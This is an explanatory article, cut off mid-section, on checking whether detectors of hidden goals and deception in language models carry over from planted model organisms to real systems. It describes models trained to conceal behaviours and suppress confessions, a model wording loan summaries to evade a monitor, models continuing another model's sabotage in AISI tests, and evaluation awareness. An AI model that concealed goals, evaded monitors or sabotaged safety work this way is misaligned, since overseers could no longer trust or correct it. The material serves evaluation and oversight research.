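# How to check that testbed results carry over to real AI systems without ground-truth labels

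## Why success on planted cases is hard to confirm on a real model

An AI model may pursue a goal that it does not disclose, or withhold information when a user asks for it. Researchers have built a range of methods for detecting this, and they mostly test them on models in which they planted the hidden goal or information themselves, so that they can check the results. It is hard to confirm that a method that succeeds on these models also succeeds on an ordinary one.

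Suppose a team tests a deception detector on a model it has trained to deceive. The detector catches 90 of 100 deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The team then runs it on a model that its company wants to release, and it flags some conversations. The team can't tell which of these flags are right, because nobody planted deception in this model and there are no known answers to check against. The 90% and 1% rates don't settle this either, because the share of correct flags also depends on how common deception is in the new model, which is part of what the team wanted to find out.

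The team is looking for *hidden structure*, which is a goal, belief, piece of knowledge or conditional behaviour that a model has but does not show or admit when asked. It uses a *detector*, which is any method for judging whether a hidden property is present, from a classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) to an audit by people. The 100 planted conversations form a *testbed*, a set of models or situations whose hidden structure is known because someone put it there. The model awaiting release is the *target system*, the real model, trained for use, on which the detector is meant to work.

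The team lacks *ground-truth labels* for that target system. A ground-truth label is a trustworthy record, independent of the detector under test, of whether a case has the hidden property. If the team rereads the flagged conversations and finds them suspicious because the detector flagged them, those judgments are not ground-truth labels. Without such labels, the team cannot confirm its *transfer claim* that the detector's performance on the testbed also holds, to a stated degree, on the target system.

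### How researchers make a model organism

Most testbeds consist of *model organisms*, models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a particular unwanted property in order to study it. The term comes from biology, where a rat can stand in for a human. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), such a surrogate has to respond to an intervention as its target would, at least in the processes under study. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* for building them in AI, partly so that researchers could test which techniques catch deception they already know is there. But an AI model organism is more like a mouse strain bred to develop tumours than an ordinary laboratory mouse, because the researcher has supplied the disease, which may differ from the natural one even where the symptoms match.

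Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 model organisms and set out the recipe in detail. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model, and trained it to play a fictitious assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Transcript distillation** trains the model on example conversations that show the behaviour. For each behaviour, a second AI model played PRISM-4 and produced 3,000 such conversations. The researchers mixed in 3,000 ordinary ones so that the trained model would stay normal on most inputs.
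- **Synthetic document fine-tuning** trains the model on invented documents that describe the behaviour. Here the researchers generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved this way. The training contains no demonstrations, yet the model shows the behaviour once its prompt identifies it as PRISM-4.

After either method of planting, the models' replies often revealed the planted behaviour when asked about it, which made the models poor practice for finding hidden behaviours. The researchers therefore used an automated attacker to draw out these confessions, had another model rewrite the replies to remove them, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. One of the two variants of this training also penalised the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two training variants gives the 56 models.

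An attempt to plant a property in a model can fail. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one way to check whether it worked. The researchers used invented documents to teach a model that reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, have 52 odd biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and found that it also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except the high scores they supposedly earn, so the researchers concluded that the model had the objective of pleasing reward models. The test gave them a reason to label the model this way beyond having tried to plant the objective.

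Planted labels are much easier to get than real ones, but they still need checking, because the intention to plant a behaviour is weak evidence that the model has it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a screening of 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts that should trigger it, and clearly more often than the untreated Qwen 3 14B, one of AuditBench's base models. Seven of the 13 passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more strongly than untreated Llama, but they set a lower bar and used a larger base model, so both results can be right.

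### The circle

The team in the opening example cannot simply go and collect labels on the target system. Its difficulty runs as follows:

1. The team needs a detector because it cannot see the hidden property by watching the model.
2. To validate the detector on the target system, the team needs real cases in which it already knows whether the property is present.
3. If the team had plenty of such cases, it would have some other way of telling, and would have much less need of the detector.

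The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle, and Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews his treatment of it. Steel's main examples come from biology and social policy. Toxicologists test substances on rats because they are not allowed to test them on people. To show that rats are a good stand-in, they would have to know how the substance acts in people, and then they would not need the rat test.

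Steel uses the term "simple induction" for assuming that a result carries over unless somebody finds a reason why it should not. The problem, as Trott points out, is that the less researchers know about the stand-in and the target, the freer they are to extrapolate. In the AI case, there are already reasons for doubt. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) point out in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that a planted behaviour can sit in a narrow part of the network and be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the technique under test. It can also be unlike whatever produces false statements in ordinary models.

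People who study AI models can copy the target system, rerun it thousands of times with small changes to the prompt and, if they have the weights, read its activations. Toxicologists can do none of this with a human patient, but they know who has cancer, even when they cannot prove the cause. Researchers checking a model for a hidden goal cannot directly observe whether it has one.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make this argument about deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Evaluating a detector requires examples that can be confidently labeled as deceptive or honest, and they think the field does not yet have such examples for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some goal. They accept that detectors built on simpler cases might work perfectly well on real ones, but nobody can currently show that they do, and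 a company will want that evidence before it halts a release because of an alarm.

### Where the circle is loose

Thirty labelled cases from the target system could not replace a detector that has to run over millions of conversations, but they could be used to check it, and people can sometimes get that many. For instance, a log of a software agent's actions shows whether the agent did the work it claims to have done. Casademunt and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have completed tasks that it had not. In such a case, the log shows that the claim is false but not why the model made it.

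Refuting a transfer claim also takes much less evidence than proving one. Suppose investigators independently confirm ten real cases of deception, and the detector had flagged only two of them. The claim that it catches 90% is then very unlikely to be true, even if every other conversation stays unlabelled. If it had flagged all ten, that would support the claim, but less than it seems to, because deceptions found by other means are probably the clumsier ones.

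Researchers can also partly compare the testbed with the target system without already knowing the answer they want. Steel proposes this solution, which he calls comparative process tracing. For example, aflatoxins, a group of toxins, cause cancer in rats, but studies in mice found no such effect, so toxicologists had to decide which animal better resembles people. They compared the stages of metabolism where a difference would matter and found that mice detoxify aflatoxins very effectively at a stage where rats and humans do not. They could therefore conclude that rats were the better model without testing aflatoxins on people.

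A comparison of this kind can also count against an AI testbed. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from 2026, examined AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. The models mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2% of 18,584 completions, with no system prompt to bring it up. A real model with a secret would have no such invented documents to leak, so an auditor who succeeds by spotting the leak has shown little about real models. Seeing this requires no labels from the target system. Commenters objected to the note's wider claim that model organisms are badly damaged. One of AuditBench's makers replied that the main AuditBench results came from the Llama models, while these leaks came from the smaller Qwen ones.

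Another way to reduce the circularity is to make the planted case harder than any real one. Francis Rhys Ward (2026), in *Three types of model organism*, calls these worst-case model organisms: if a technique works on them, it should also work on the real model. The inference is sound if the planted case really is harder, but that is itself a claim about the real model, and Ward accepts that one needs good reason to believe it. He counts AuditBench among the worst-case sets, but the leaks suggest that a model trained to keep a secret may still reveal it in ways its makers did not intend.

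### Three ways a label can be missing

"There is no ground truth" can mean three quite different things, and they call for different responses.

Sometimes **the label can be obtained, but only with a lot of work**. If a model picked up a hidden goal from an identifiable part of its training data, its developer holds that data and could search it. In Anthropic's exercise, the three teams with access to the training data traced the model's behaviour to the documents about reward models, and the one team without access failed. Anthropic cautions that a real flaw need not have such a compact source. Casademunt and colleagues built labels for latent knowledge, using several Chinese models that give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally give correct answers too, which is evidence that they contain the correct information. The researchers generated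 960 questions and kept the 100 that drew the least accurate answers, ten for tuning their techniques and 90 for the test. They then sampled 20 answers to each question from an uncensored model, split these into single facts, used another model to verify them and dropped any fact that appeared fewer than three times. This left more than 1,500 facts.

Sometimes **the label exists, but the people who need it can't get it**. If a supplier has trained a secret loyalty into a model, people at the supplier know, but the customer can't make them tell. Or a model may act on its goal only when it is confident that no one is testing it. There is a fact about what it would do then, but testers may be unable to build a convincing enough test to find out. Even people who plant something in a model can be unable to confirm that it is there. Smith and colleagues describe a case in which researchers insert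 a false belief into a model and then train the model to conceal it. If the model no longer behaves as though it held the belief, it is hard to check that the insertion worked. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts. For example, a model that has come to believe its user is a woman may adapt its advice accordingly while refusing to state the belief. This helps, but it restricts which beliefs researchers can study.

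There may also be **no fact for the label to record**. Smith and colleagues treat a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief predicts the system's behaviour, and several attributions can predict the same behaviour. For example, if a person has left a keycard at home, there may be no deeper truth about whether he believes that it is on the bed, in the bedroom or on some flat surface. What models appear to believe also shifts with the prompt. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. There may be no answer to whether it still "knew" all along that it was Gemini.

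Goals can be indeterminate in the same way. Anthropic's five held-out biases are good evidence that its model had not merely learned 47 separate habits. But they don't show whether the model wants high scores or wants to behave as reward models prefer. If those two desires would produce the same behavior in every situation, a label that picked one of them would not record any fact about the model. More money or better access cannot fix this. The person making the claim has to restate it as one that is either true or false, such as a prediction of what the model will do in a given range of situations.

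### Four partial remedies

Researchers can get some evidence about transfer in four ways without many real labels. In a *blinded auditing game*, investigators try to find what their colleagues planted without being told what it is, as Anthropic's four teams did, and the colleagues score them against the known answer. Researchers can also look for *agreement across testbeds* by building model organisms of the same property by several independent routes, as Ward recommends, since a finding that holds on all of them is less likely to come from the quirks of one. A *natural experiment* uses a real model with hidden behaviour that people know about from another source and that nobody planted for research, as with the censored Chinese models. In a *retrospective check*, a developer keeps the detector's results from before a release or an incident and compares them with what investigators later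 establish. This gives labels from the target system itself, but only for the failures that come to light.

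## Stating the claim so that evidence could refute it

All four remedies give evidence for or against a transfer claim, so a team must decide what it is claiming before using them. "Our deception detector works on production models" is too vague, because no result would force the team to withdraw it. If the detector misses a case, the team can say the deception was unusual, and if it flags honest conversations, the team can blame the threshold.

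### What a testable claim contains

The team can fix this by writing down seven things. The table shows them for the opening example, supposing that the team's new model is a coding assistant. *Sensitivity* is how often the detector flags a case that has the property, and the *false-positive rate* is how often it flags a case that doesn't.

| Part of the claim | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Method and settings | Version 3 of the detector, flagging every conversation that scores above 0.7 |
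| Property | The assistant tells the user that it ran a test which it did not run |
| Testbed population | 100 conversations with planted false reports and 100 honest ones, all from one model organism |
| Target population | All coding sessions with the new model in October |
| Performance measure | Sensitivity and false-positive rate, counted per conversation |
| Tolerated loss | Sensitivity may fall from 90% to 70%, and the false-positive rate may rise from 1% to 2% |
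| Result that would count against it | The detector catches 16 or fewer of 30 confirmed false reports |

The property is much narrower than "deception" so that the team can check it against logs of which tests the assistant ran. To find its 30 cases, the team should compare logs with reports in a random sample of sessions, because checking only flagged sessions would leave out every case the detector missed. If one session in 200 contains a false report, the team needs about 6,000 sessions, which is practical only because a script can do the comparison.

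The cut-off of 16 comes from the binomial distribution. If the true sensitivity were 70%, the detector would catch 16 or fewer of 30 only about 4% of the time. The team would need at least 26 catches to conclude with similar confidence that sensitivity is above 70%, and anything from 17 to 25 would be inconclusive. It is better to set these cut-offs in advance, as with a preregistered forecast of production behaviour, because a team that already has 22 catches will be tempted to call that a success.

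Naming the version and the threshold matters because a great deal can depend on which output counts as a flag. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, along with the language model that judges its conversations. The faults were ordinary software defects, such as a muddled shopping cart. Over 220 test conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. The automatic gate that could block a faulty version failed none of them, because it reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and did not use the judge's scores. The claim that the system detects bugs is therefore true only if the judge's notes count as flags.

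The team also needs to be careful about which population the claim covers. The 100 planted conversations all come from one model organism, so the team can use them to estimate how well the detector would do on more conversations with that organism. For a claim about the next production model, the sample size is the number of models tested, which here is one.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) give an example of a suitably restricted claim. They tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on two benign models and three models trained to sabotage the company without hiding it. A human auditor working with an automated one identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The researchers concluded that the audit would probably notice if current Claude models were *overtly* trying to sabotage Anthropic, a claim that does not cover concealed sabotage. Detecting three out of three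 is still weak evidence, because even if the three models were a random sample of all possible overt saboteurs, the result would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37%.

### How much to claim

A transfer claim can be more or less ambitious:

1. **The detector beats chance on the target system.** It flags cases with the property more often than cases without it.
2. **The ranking of methods carries over.** If detector A did better than detector B on the testbed, it also does better on the target.
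3. **A lower bound on sensitivity holds.** For example, the detector catches at least 70% of real cases while flagging no more than 2% of the others.
4. **The exact rates hold.** Sensitivity is still 90% and the false-positive rate is still 1%, within the error of measurement.

The list runs only roughly from weak to strong, because A may still beat B when both have become nearly useless.

How much a team should claim depends on what it wants to do with the detector. If reviewers only want to know which conversations to read first, the detector only has to beat chance. One that flags 5% of deceptive conversations and 1% of the others would help them. Researchers choosing which of two methods to develop further need only the ranking, which they can easily test by running both methods on the same confirmed cases at the same false-positive rate. But a company that wants to release a model because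 the detector flagged nothing needs a lower bound on the detector's sensitivity. To estimate how common deception is, the company needs the actual sensitivity and false-positive rate, or at least a narrow range for each.

### What the flags alone can show

Suppose the team runs its detector on 10,000 unlabelled conversations with the new model, and the detector flags 150 of them, a flag rate of 1.5%. The team wants to know the *prevalence* of deception, which is the share of all conversations that are deceptive.

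Flags come from two places. Some are deceptive conversations that the detector caught, and the rest are honest ones that it flagged by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for results graded by a language model. With the testbed's rates of 90% and 1%, the team estimates 0.005 / 0.89, or 0.56%. The next table, with counts rounded, shows what happens if one of those rates differs on the new model.

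| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Prevalence | Deceptive conversations | Missed by the detector | Correct flags out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.56% | 56 | 6 | 51 |
| 30% | 1% | 1.72% | 172 | 121 | 52 |
| 90% | 1.5% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows fit the 150 flags equally well. If sensitivity has dropped to 30%, about a third of the flags are still right, but the detector misses about twenty times as many deceptive conversations. If the false-positive rate has risen by half a percentage point, every flag is a false alarm. The team cannot rule out a rise that small even on the testbed, because one false alarm among 100 honest conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

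Medical researchers have the same difficulty, even with far better labels. Edwards and colleagues consider a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

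Unlabelled data can still refute some claims. If the detector had flagged only 40 of the 10,000 conversations, the formula would give a prevalence of minus 0.67%. Even if every conversation were honest, a false-positive rate of 1% should have produced about 100 flags, so the claim that the exact rates carry over would be wrong. A slightly negative estimate is weaker evidence, because sampling error or a poorly measured false-positive rate can produce it. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the estimator often gives such values.

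The team can also confirm one part of its claim, that the false-positive rate is at most 2%. Even if all 150 flags are mistakes, the rate stays within that limit as long as at least 7,500 of the 10,000 conversations are honest. The team can't confirm sensitivity this way, because any number of the 9,850 unflagged conversations could be deceptive.

Edwards and colleagues suggest that researchers without good validation data report the estimate over a range of plausible error rates, excluding combinations that are inconsistent with the flag rate. If the team thinks that sensitivity is between 30% and 90% and the false-positive rate is between 0.5% and 1.5%, its 150 flags imply a prevalence between zero and 3.4%. This wide range summarizes what the team knows better than the single figure of 0.56%.

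### Why more unlabelled data does not help

With another million conversations, the team could estimate the flag rate more precisely, but it still couldn't determine which row of the table is right. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Let *x* be what the detector reads, such as a conversation or the model's activations, and *y* the true label. Suppose the team knew exactly how often each *x* occurs with each *y* on the testbed, and how often each *x* occurs on the target. To work out an arbitrary detector's accuracy on the target, it would still need a further assumption that determines p(y | x) on the target, the probability that a conversation with given features is deceptive.

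Without an assumption of that kind, p(y | x) can be anything. If all 150 flagged conversations are deceptive and the other 9,850 are honest, the detector is perfect. If the reverse is true, it is wrong every time, but the unlabelled data would look the same.

Either of two common assumptions would settle the question, but they give very different answers. Suppose the detector flagged 91 conversations on the testbed, 90 of them correctly, and did not flag 109 others, 10 of which were deceptive.

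- Under **label shift**, deceptive conversations look the same on the target as on the testbed, and so do honest ones, but the mix of the two changes. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate then carry over, and prevalence is 0.56%.
- Under **covariate shift**, the mix of features changes, but a conversation with given features is as likely to be deceptive as it was on the testbed. If the flag is the only feature the team uses, then about 148 of the 150 flagged conversations are deceptive, and so are about 904 of the 9,850 others. Prevalence is 10.5%, and sensitivity has fallen to 14%.

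Garg and colleagues prove for a similar example that any method that consistently estimates the error correctly under one of these assumptions will estimate it incorrectly under the other. The data do not show which assumption holds.

The covariate shift assumption is hard to believe here. The researchers chose to make half of the testbed deceptive, so the 10 in 109 partly reflects their choice. Concealment makes the assumption even less plausible, because an honest model and a deceptive model that is behaving well for now can produce the same transcript. For a detector that uses only transcripts, the same *x* can then have different values of *y*. The assumption also requires the testbed to cover every kind of input that occurs on the target, and a newly trained model may well have activations unlike any in the model organism.

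Label shift is more plausible, and the prevalence formula depends on it whenever a team plugs in testbed rates. But it requires the detector to respond to real deception as it does to planted deception, which is most of what the transfer claim was supposed to establish. If training has taught the new model to hide the signs the detector relies on, sensitivity falls even though honest conversations look the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a similar condition for AI graders, the "judge-invariance assumption", which researchers need if they want to reuse a grader's error rates from one model on another. The paper also warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity is not much higher than the false-positive rate, so a weak detector gives a poor estimate even if the assumption holds.

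There is a third approach, which limits how bad the target error can be instead of estimating it. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one population should do well on another. The resulting bound has roughly this form:

target error ≤ testbed error + difference between the unlabelled populations + λ

Here λ is the lowest combined error that any single detector of the kind under study could have on the two populations. The team can estimate the other two terms without labels from the target. But *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls λ nonestimable, and notes that researchers usually need at least some target labels to estimate it. If planted and natural lies leave different traces in a model's activations, there may be no single detector that catches both. In that case λ is large, and the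 team can't tell this from the unlabelled data.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that also assuming covariate shift cannot make up for a large λ or for a large difference between the unlabelled populations. When the populations differ greatly, there are problems on which any learning algorithm has at least a 50% chance of producing a classifier that is wrong at least half the time, however much testbed data and unlabelled target data it receives.

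Making the testbed resemble the target does not guarantee that its results will carry over. One way to increase the resemblance is to give more weight to the planted conversations that look most like production traffic. Ben David and colleagues show that such reweighting can greatly improve the result on one problem and ruin it on another, even when the two problems look identical in the available data. Another way is to process the activations so that those from the testbed and the target look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the features match and the testbed error is low, but the classifier still fails to transfer.

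These proofs show what can happen, but ordinary shifts are often easier to handle, and Garg and colleagues also built an estimator that works well on many of them. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled examples above it equals the share the classifier gets right. The share of unlabelled target examples above the same threshold is then the estimated accuracy. On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best variant was off by less than one percentage point on average. But when the photographs showed new kinds of the objects within each class, its average error was between 7 and 18 points. The shift from planted to natural deception is probably more like a new kind of object than a change of camera. Garg and colleagues could tell when their estimator had failed only because they had labels for the target photographs.

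### Reading a null result

When auditors find nothing, they can easily overstate the result. Suppose they run a model 300 times in situations where it could misbehave, and their detector never flags anything. The rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the detector's flag rate at 3 divided by the number of runs, or 1% here. If the long-run flag rate were 1%, 300 runs without a flag would happen only about 5% of the time.

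But this 1% limits only the rate of misbehaviour that the detector catches. To get a limit on the true rate, the auditors have to divide by the detector's sensitivity. At 90% sensitivity the true rate could be as high as 1.1%, and at 20% it could be as high as 5%. If sensitivity is zero, the auditors learn nothing from 300 clean runs. The coffee-ordering gate came close to zero sensitivity in one batch, where it flagged none of 100 conversations, while people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

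Even a sound upper limit of 1% on the misbehaviour rate may not be reassuring. A model that misbehaves on average once in 1,000 runs has about a 74% chance of completing 300 test runs without misbehaving, but it would misbehave roughly 1,000 times in a million conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query draws out the unwanted behaviour. It then measures how this probability rises from the worst 1% of queries to the worst 0.1%, and extrapolates to the far rarer queries that turn up only in deployment. This method helps only if someone would recognise the behaviour when it happened.

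The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a null result of this kind in *Investigating models for misalignment*, which reports no research sabotage by three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives the details and reports the same result for OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and was given tasks it could deliberately do badly, such as producing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. A second model simulated the user and the results of any commands, and a language-model grader checked the transcripts for sabotage.

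The grader flagged some transcripts. The researchers read a subset and judged every one to be a false alarm, mostly because the model had given reasonable grounds for doing less than its best work. They had no confirmed sabotage to tune the grader on, so they found the grader hard to improve and relied on human reading for their conclusion. The procedure's sensitivity is therefore unknown, and the number of clean runs can't be converted into an upper limit on how often these models would sabotage research.

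Souly and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tried a restricted set of scenarios and looked only at sabotage of safety research. A model might also refrain from sabotage unless it was highly confident of not being caught, or unless it met some trigger that the scenarios did not contain. If so, the test has zero sensitivity to that model, and more runs of the same kind would not help.

Another worry is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. The researchers made their simulation resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, closely enough that on ordinary tasks the models could not reliably tell its transcripts from AISI's real usage. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to tell from real usage, often because the situations were so sensitive. Across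 all the scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

Souly and colleagues call their result initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage, and it can't support a much stronger claim. It does count against the idea that these models clumsily sabotage safety research whenever they get the chance.

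AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a follow-up test of four newer Claude models in 297 scenarios. Again, no model sabotaged research unprompted. If each scenario counted as one independent run, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of detected sabotage. But the researchers built the scenarios by combining motives, methods and threats to the model, rather than sampling at random from the model's real work, so the 1% bound does not apply to that work.

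The researchers also placed the models in the middle of a task that another model had already begun to sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. A model that does not start sabotage may still continue it. AISI is unsure whether models that continue sabotage are also more likely to start it in untested situations.

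Since researchers planted the sabotage in these transcripts, auditors could also mix them in with the ordinary ones and count how many the grader catches. Treutlein and colleagues did something similar for Anthropic's audit when they included three known saboteurs. If a grader caught 27 of 30 planted cases, a null result from it would mean much more than one from an untested grader. But the 90% would still be a sensitivity to planted sabotage. Auditors who divided by it to get a limit on a real model's sabotage rate would be making a transfer claim, that the grader catches the real model's sabotage at the same rate.

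## Deciding which real cases can be given a label

Auditors need real cases with known answers to find out whether a grader catches a real model's sabotage as often as it catches planted sabotage. Whether they can get such cases depends mostly on which property they want to label. For example, they can use a coding assistant's log to check whether it ran a test that it reported, but not whether it was trying to deceive its user, because an assistant that mixed up two test runs would leave the same log as one that lied.

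Smith and colleagues went through settings that researchers use to evaluate deception detectors, looking for replies that seem deceptive but may have another explanation. They found three other explanations: the reply may be a reflex, it may be role-play, or the prompt may have changed what the model believes.

### Why a false statement may not be strategic deception

Smith and colleagues want labels for deception that relies on what the deceiver expects its target to believe, as when a poker player bluffs. A stick insect's appearance and an opossum's playing dead also deceive predators, but neither animal needs any idea of what the predator thinks. Smith and colleagues think developers can already measure simpler misleading habits, such as flattery, and train them away. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum than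 to the poker player.

Other cases are harder to label. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The model may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow setting, but they would want to investigate before labelling the case.

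Researchers can change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned a routine. A team could likewise tell the loan model that nobody is monitoring its summaries. If it then mentions nationality openly, it was probably wording its earlier summaries to evade the monitor. But this test works only if the model believes what the team tells it.

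Role-play makes it hard to assume that a model that says something false is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers often get a model to lie by giving it a part in a story, as in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In one of its prompts, the model plays a secret service agent hiding an incident at a facility that holds classified documents, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said that it was, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed there was a real President to deceive.

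They tested this by showing MASK's system prompts to several Google models and asking whether each prompt was likely to appear in deployment. For comparison, they did the same with prompts from real users of LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications. Every model except the smaller Gemma rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than the real prompts. A yes-or-no question might itself suggest that something is fake, so they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who would send each prompt. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. These results show that the models can recognise an artificial scenario when asked, but not that they do so while playing the part.

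A model may also say something false because it is trying to follow instructions. In an early version of a test called Harm Pressure, the prompt included a multiple-choice question about viruses, a statement that the right answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. A wrong letter from a model that knows the answer looks like a lie, but Gemma often went on to explain that it had answered wrongly on purpose to obstruct the user. It seems to have been trying to refuse while keeping to the required format. Smith and colleagues allow that it may instead have been trying to deceive the user and been unable to keep quiet about it.

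The third explanation is that the prompt changed the model's belief, as may have happened when Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen. They later said to it, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" This request almost always made Gemini identify itself as Gemini after a MASK prompt, but not after the Qwen prompt. In that case, Gemini did so only after long interrogation with convincing evidence, or prompts resembling jailbreaks. If Gemini sincerely believed that it was Qwen, its statement was a mistake rather than a lie, and a lie detector was right not to flag it.

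Gemini might instead have been obeying its system prompt. Smith and colleagues reject this explanation because the request did work when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". But an obedient model would behave the same way, since only the "pretend" prompt sets up a pretence that it can stop. Their better evidence comes from informal tests, in which Gemini did not take on implausible identities, such as political figures, in the same way. An obedient model should accept those too. They warn that the effect may be specific to the models they tested. The case remains undecided, so it is safest to leave it out of the labelled set.

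### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. They think all five are useful, but each leaves something unsolved.

1. **Label known falsehoods instead of deception.** Researchers ask only whether the model said something that it believes to be false, whatever its motive. They still have to establish the belief, and a prompt can change it. A model can also deceive people without saying anything false.
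2. **Use the model's written reasoning.** If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing it down. But the method labels any deception that the model does not write down as honest, and later models may be able to plan silently or in code.
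3. **Train a known belief into the model.** Researchers then have to check that the model holds the belief, and they have to use much the same techniques as they would on an ordinary model.
4. **Study deception "in the wild".** An agent that edits files and runs code can act against its own statements, which is better evidence of belief than a conversation. But a realistic task also allows more innocent explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such tasks at all.
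5. **Hope that detectors built on simple cases generalise.** They might, but nobody can show it without labelled cases of strategic deception.

Smith and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require labelling individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets a lie detector. If the model with the detector wins more than half its games, the detector is useful. However, the detector might only have learned the rules of the game. In Werewolf, it could do well by working out who is a werewolf, since werewolves have the most reason to lie. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), a discussion group that ranked evaluation designs at the workshop also favoured social deception games. Such a game gives evidence that a detector helps, but it doesn't measure the detector's sensitivity on a target system.

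### Labelling lies instead of deception

Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who commented on a draft of Smith and colleagues' paper, accepts that the work is hard but is more optimistic than they are. He thinks that for many factual statements, though not all, researchers can measure whether a model believes them, and can then label lies without determining what the model wanted.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which Marks co-wrote, sets out this position in detail. Under its definition, a statement is a lie if the model that generated it believes it is false, even if the model doesn't intend to mislead anyone and isn't considering the falsehood when it writes. For example, if a user asks for a wrong answer and the model says that the capital of France is Toronto, that is a lie. The definition covers exactly the false statements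 that someone could in principle catch using only the model's own knowledge, which matters most when a model knows more than its overseers.

This deals with much of the difficulty over reflexes and role-play, because the motive no longer affects the label. It doesn't deal with changed beliefs, and Wang and colleagues concede that a model may believe different things in two contexts without either being its "real" belief. They think their own five test settings avoid the problem in practice. Three of these settings show how much the strength of the evidence can vary:

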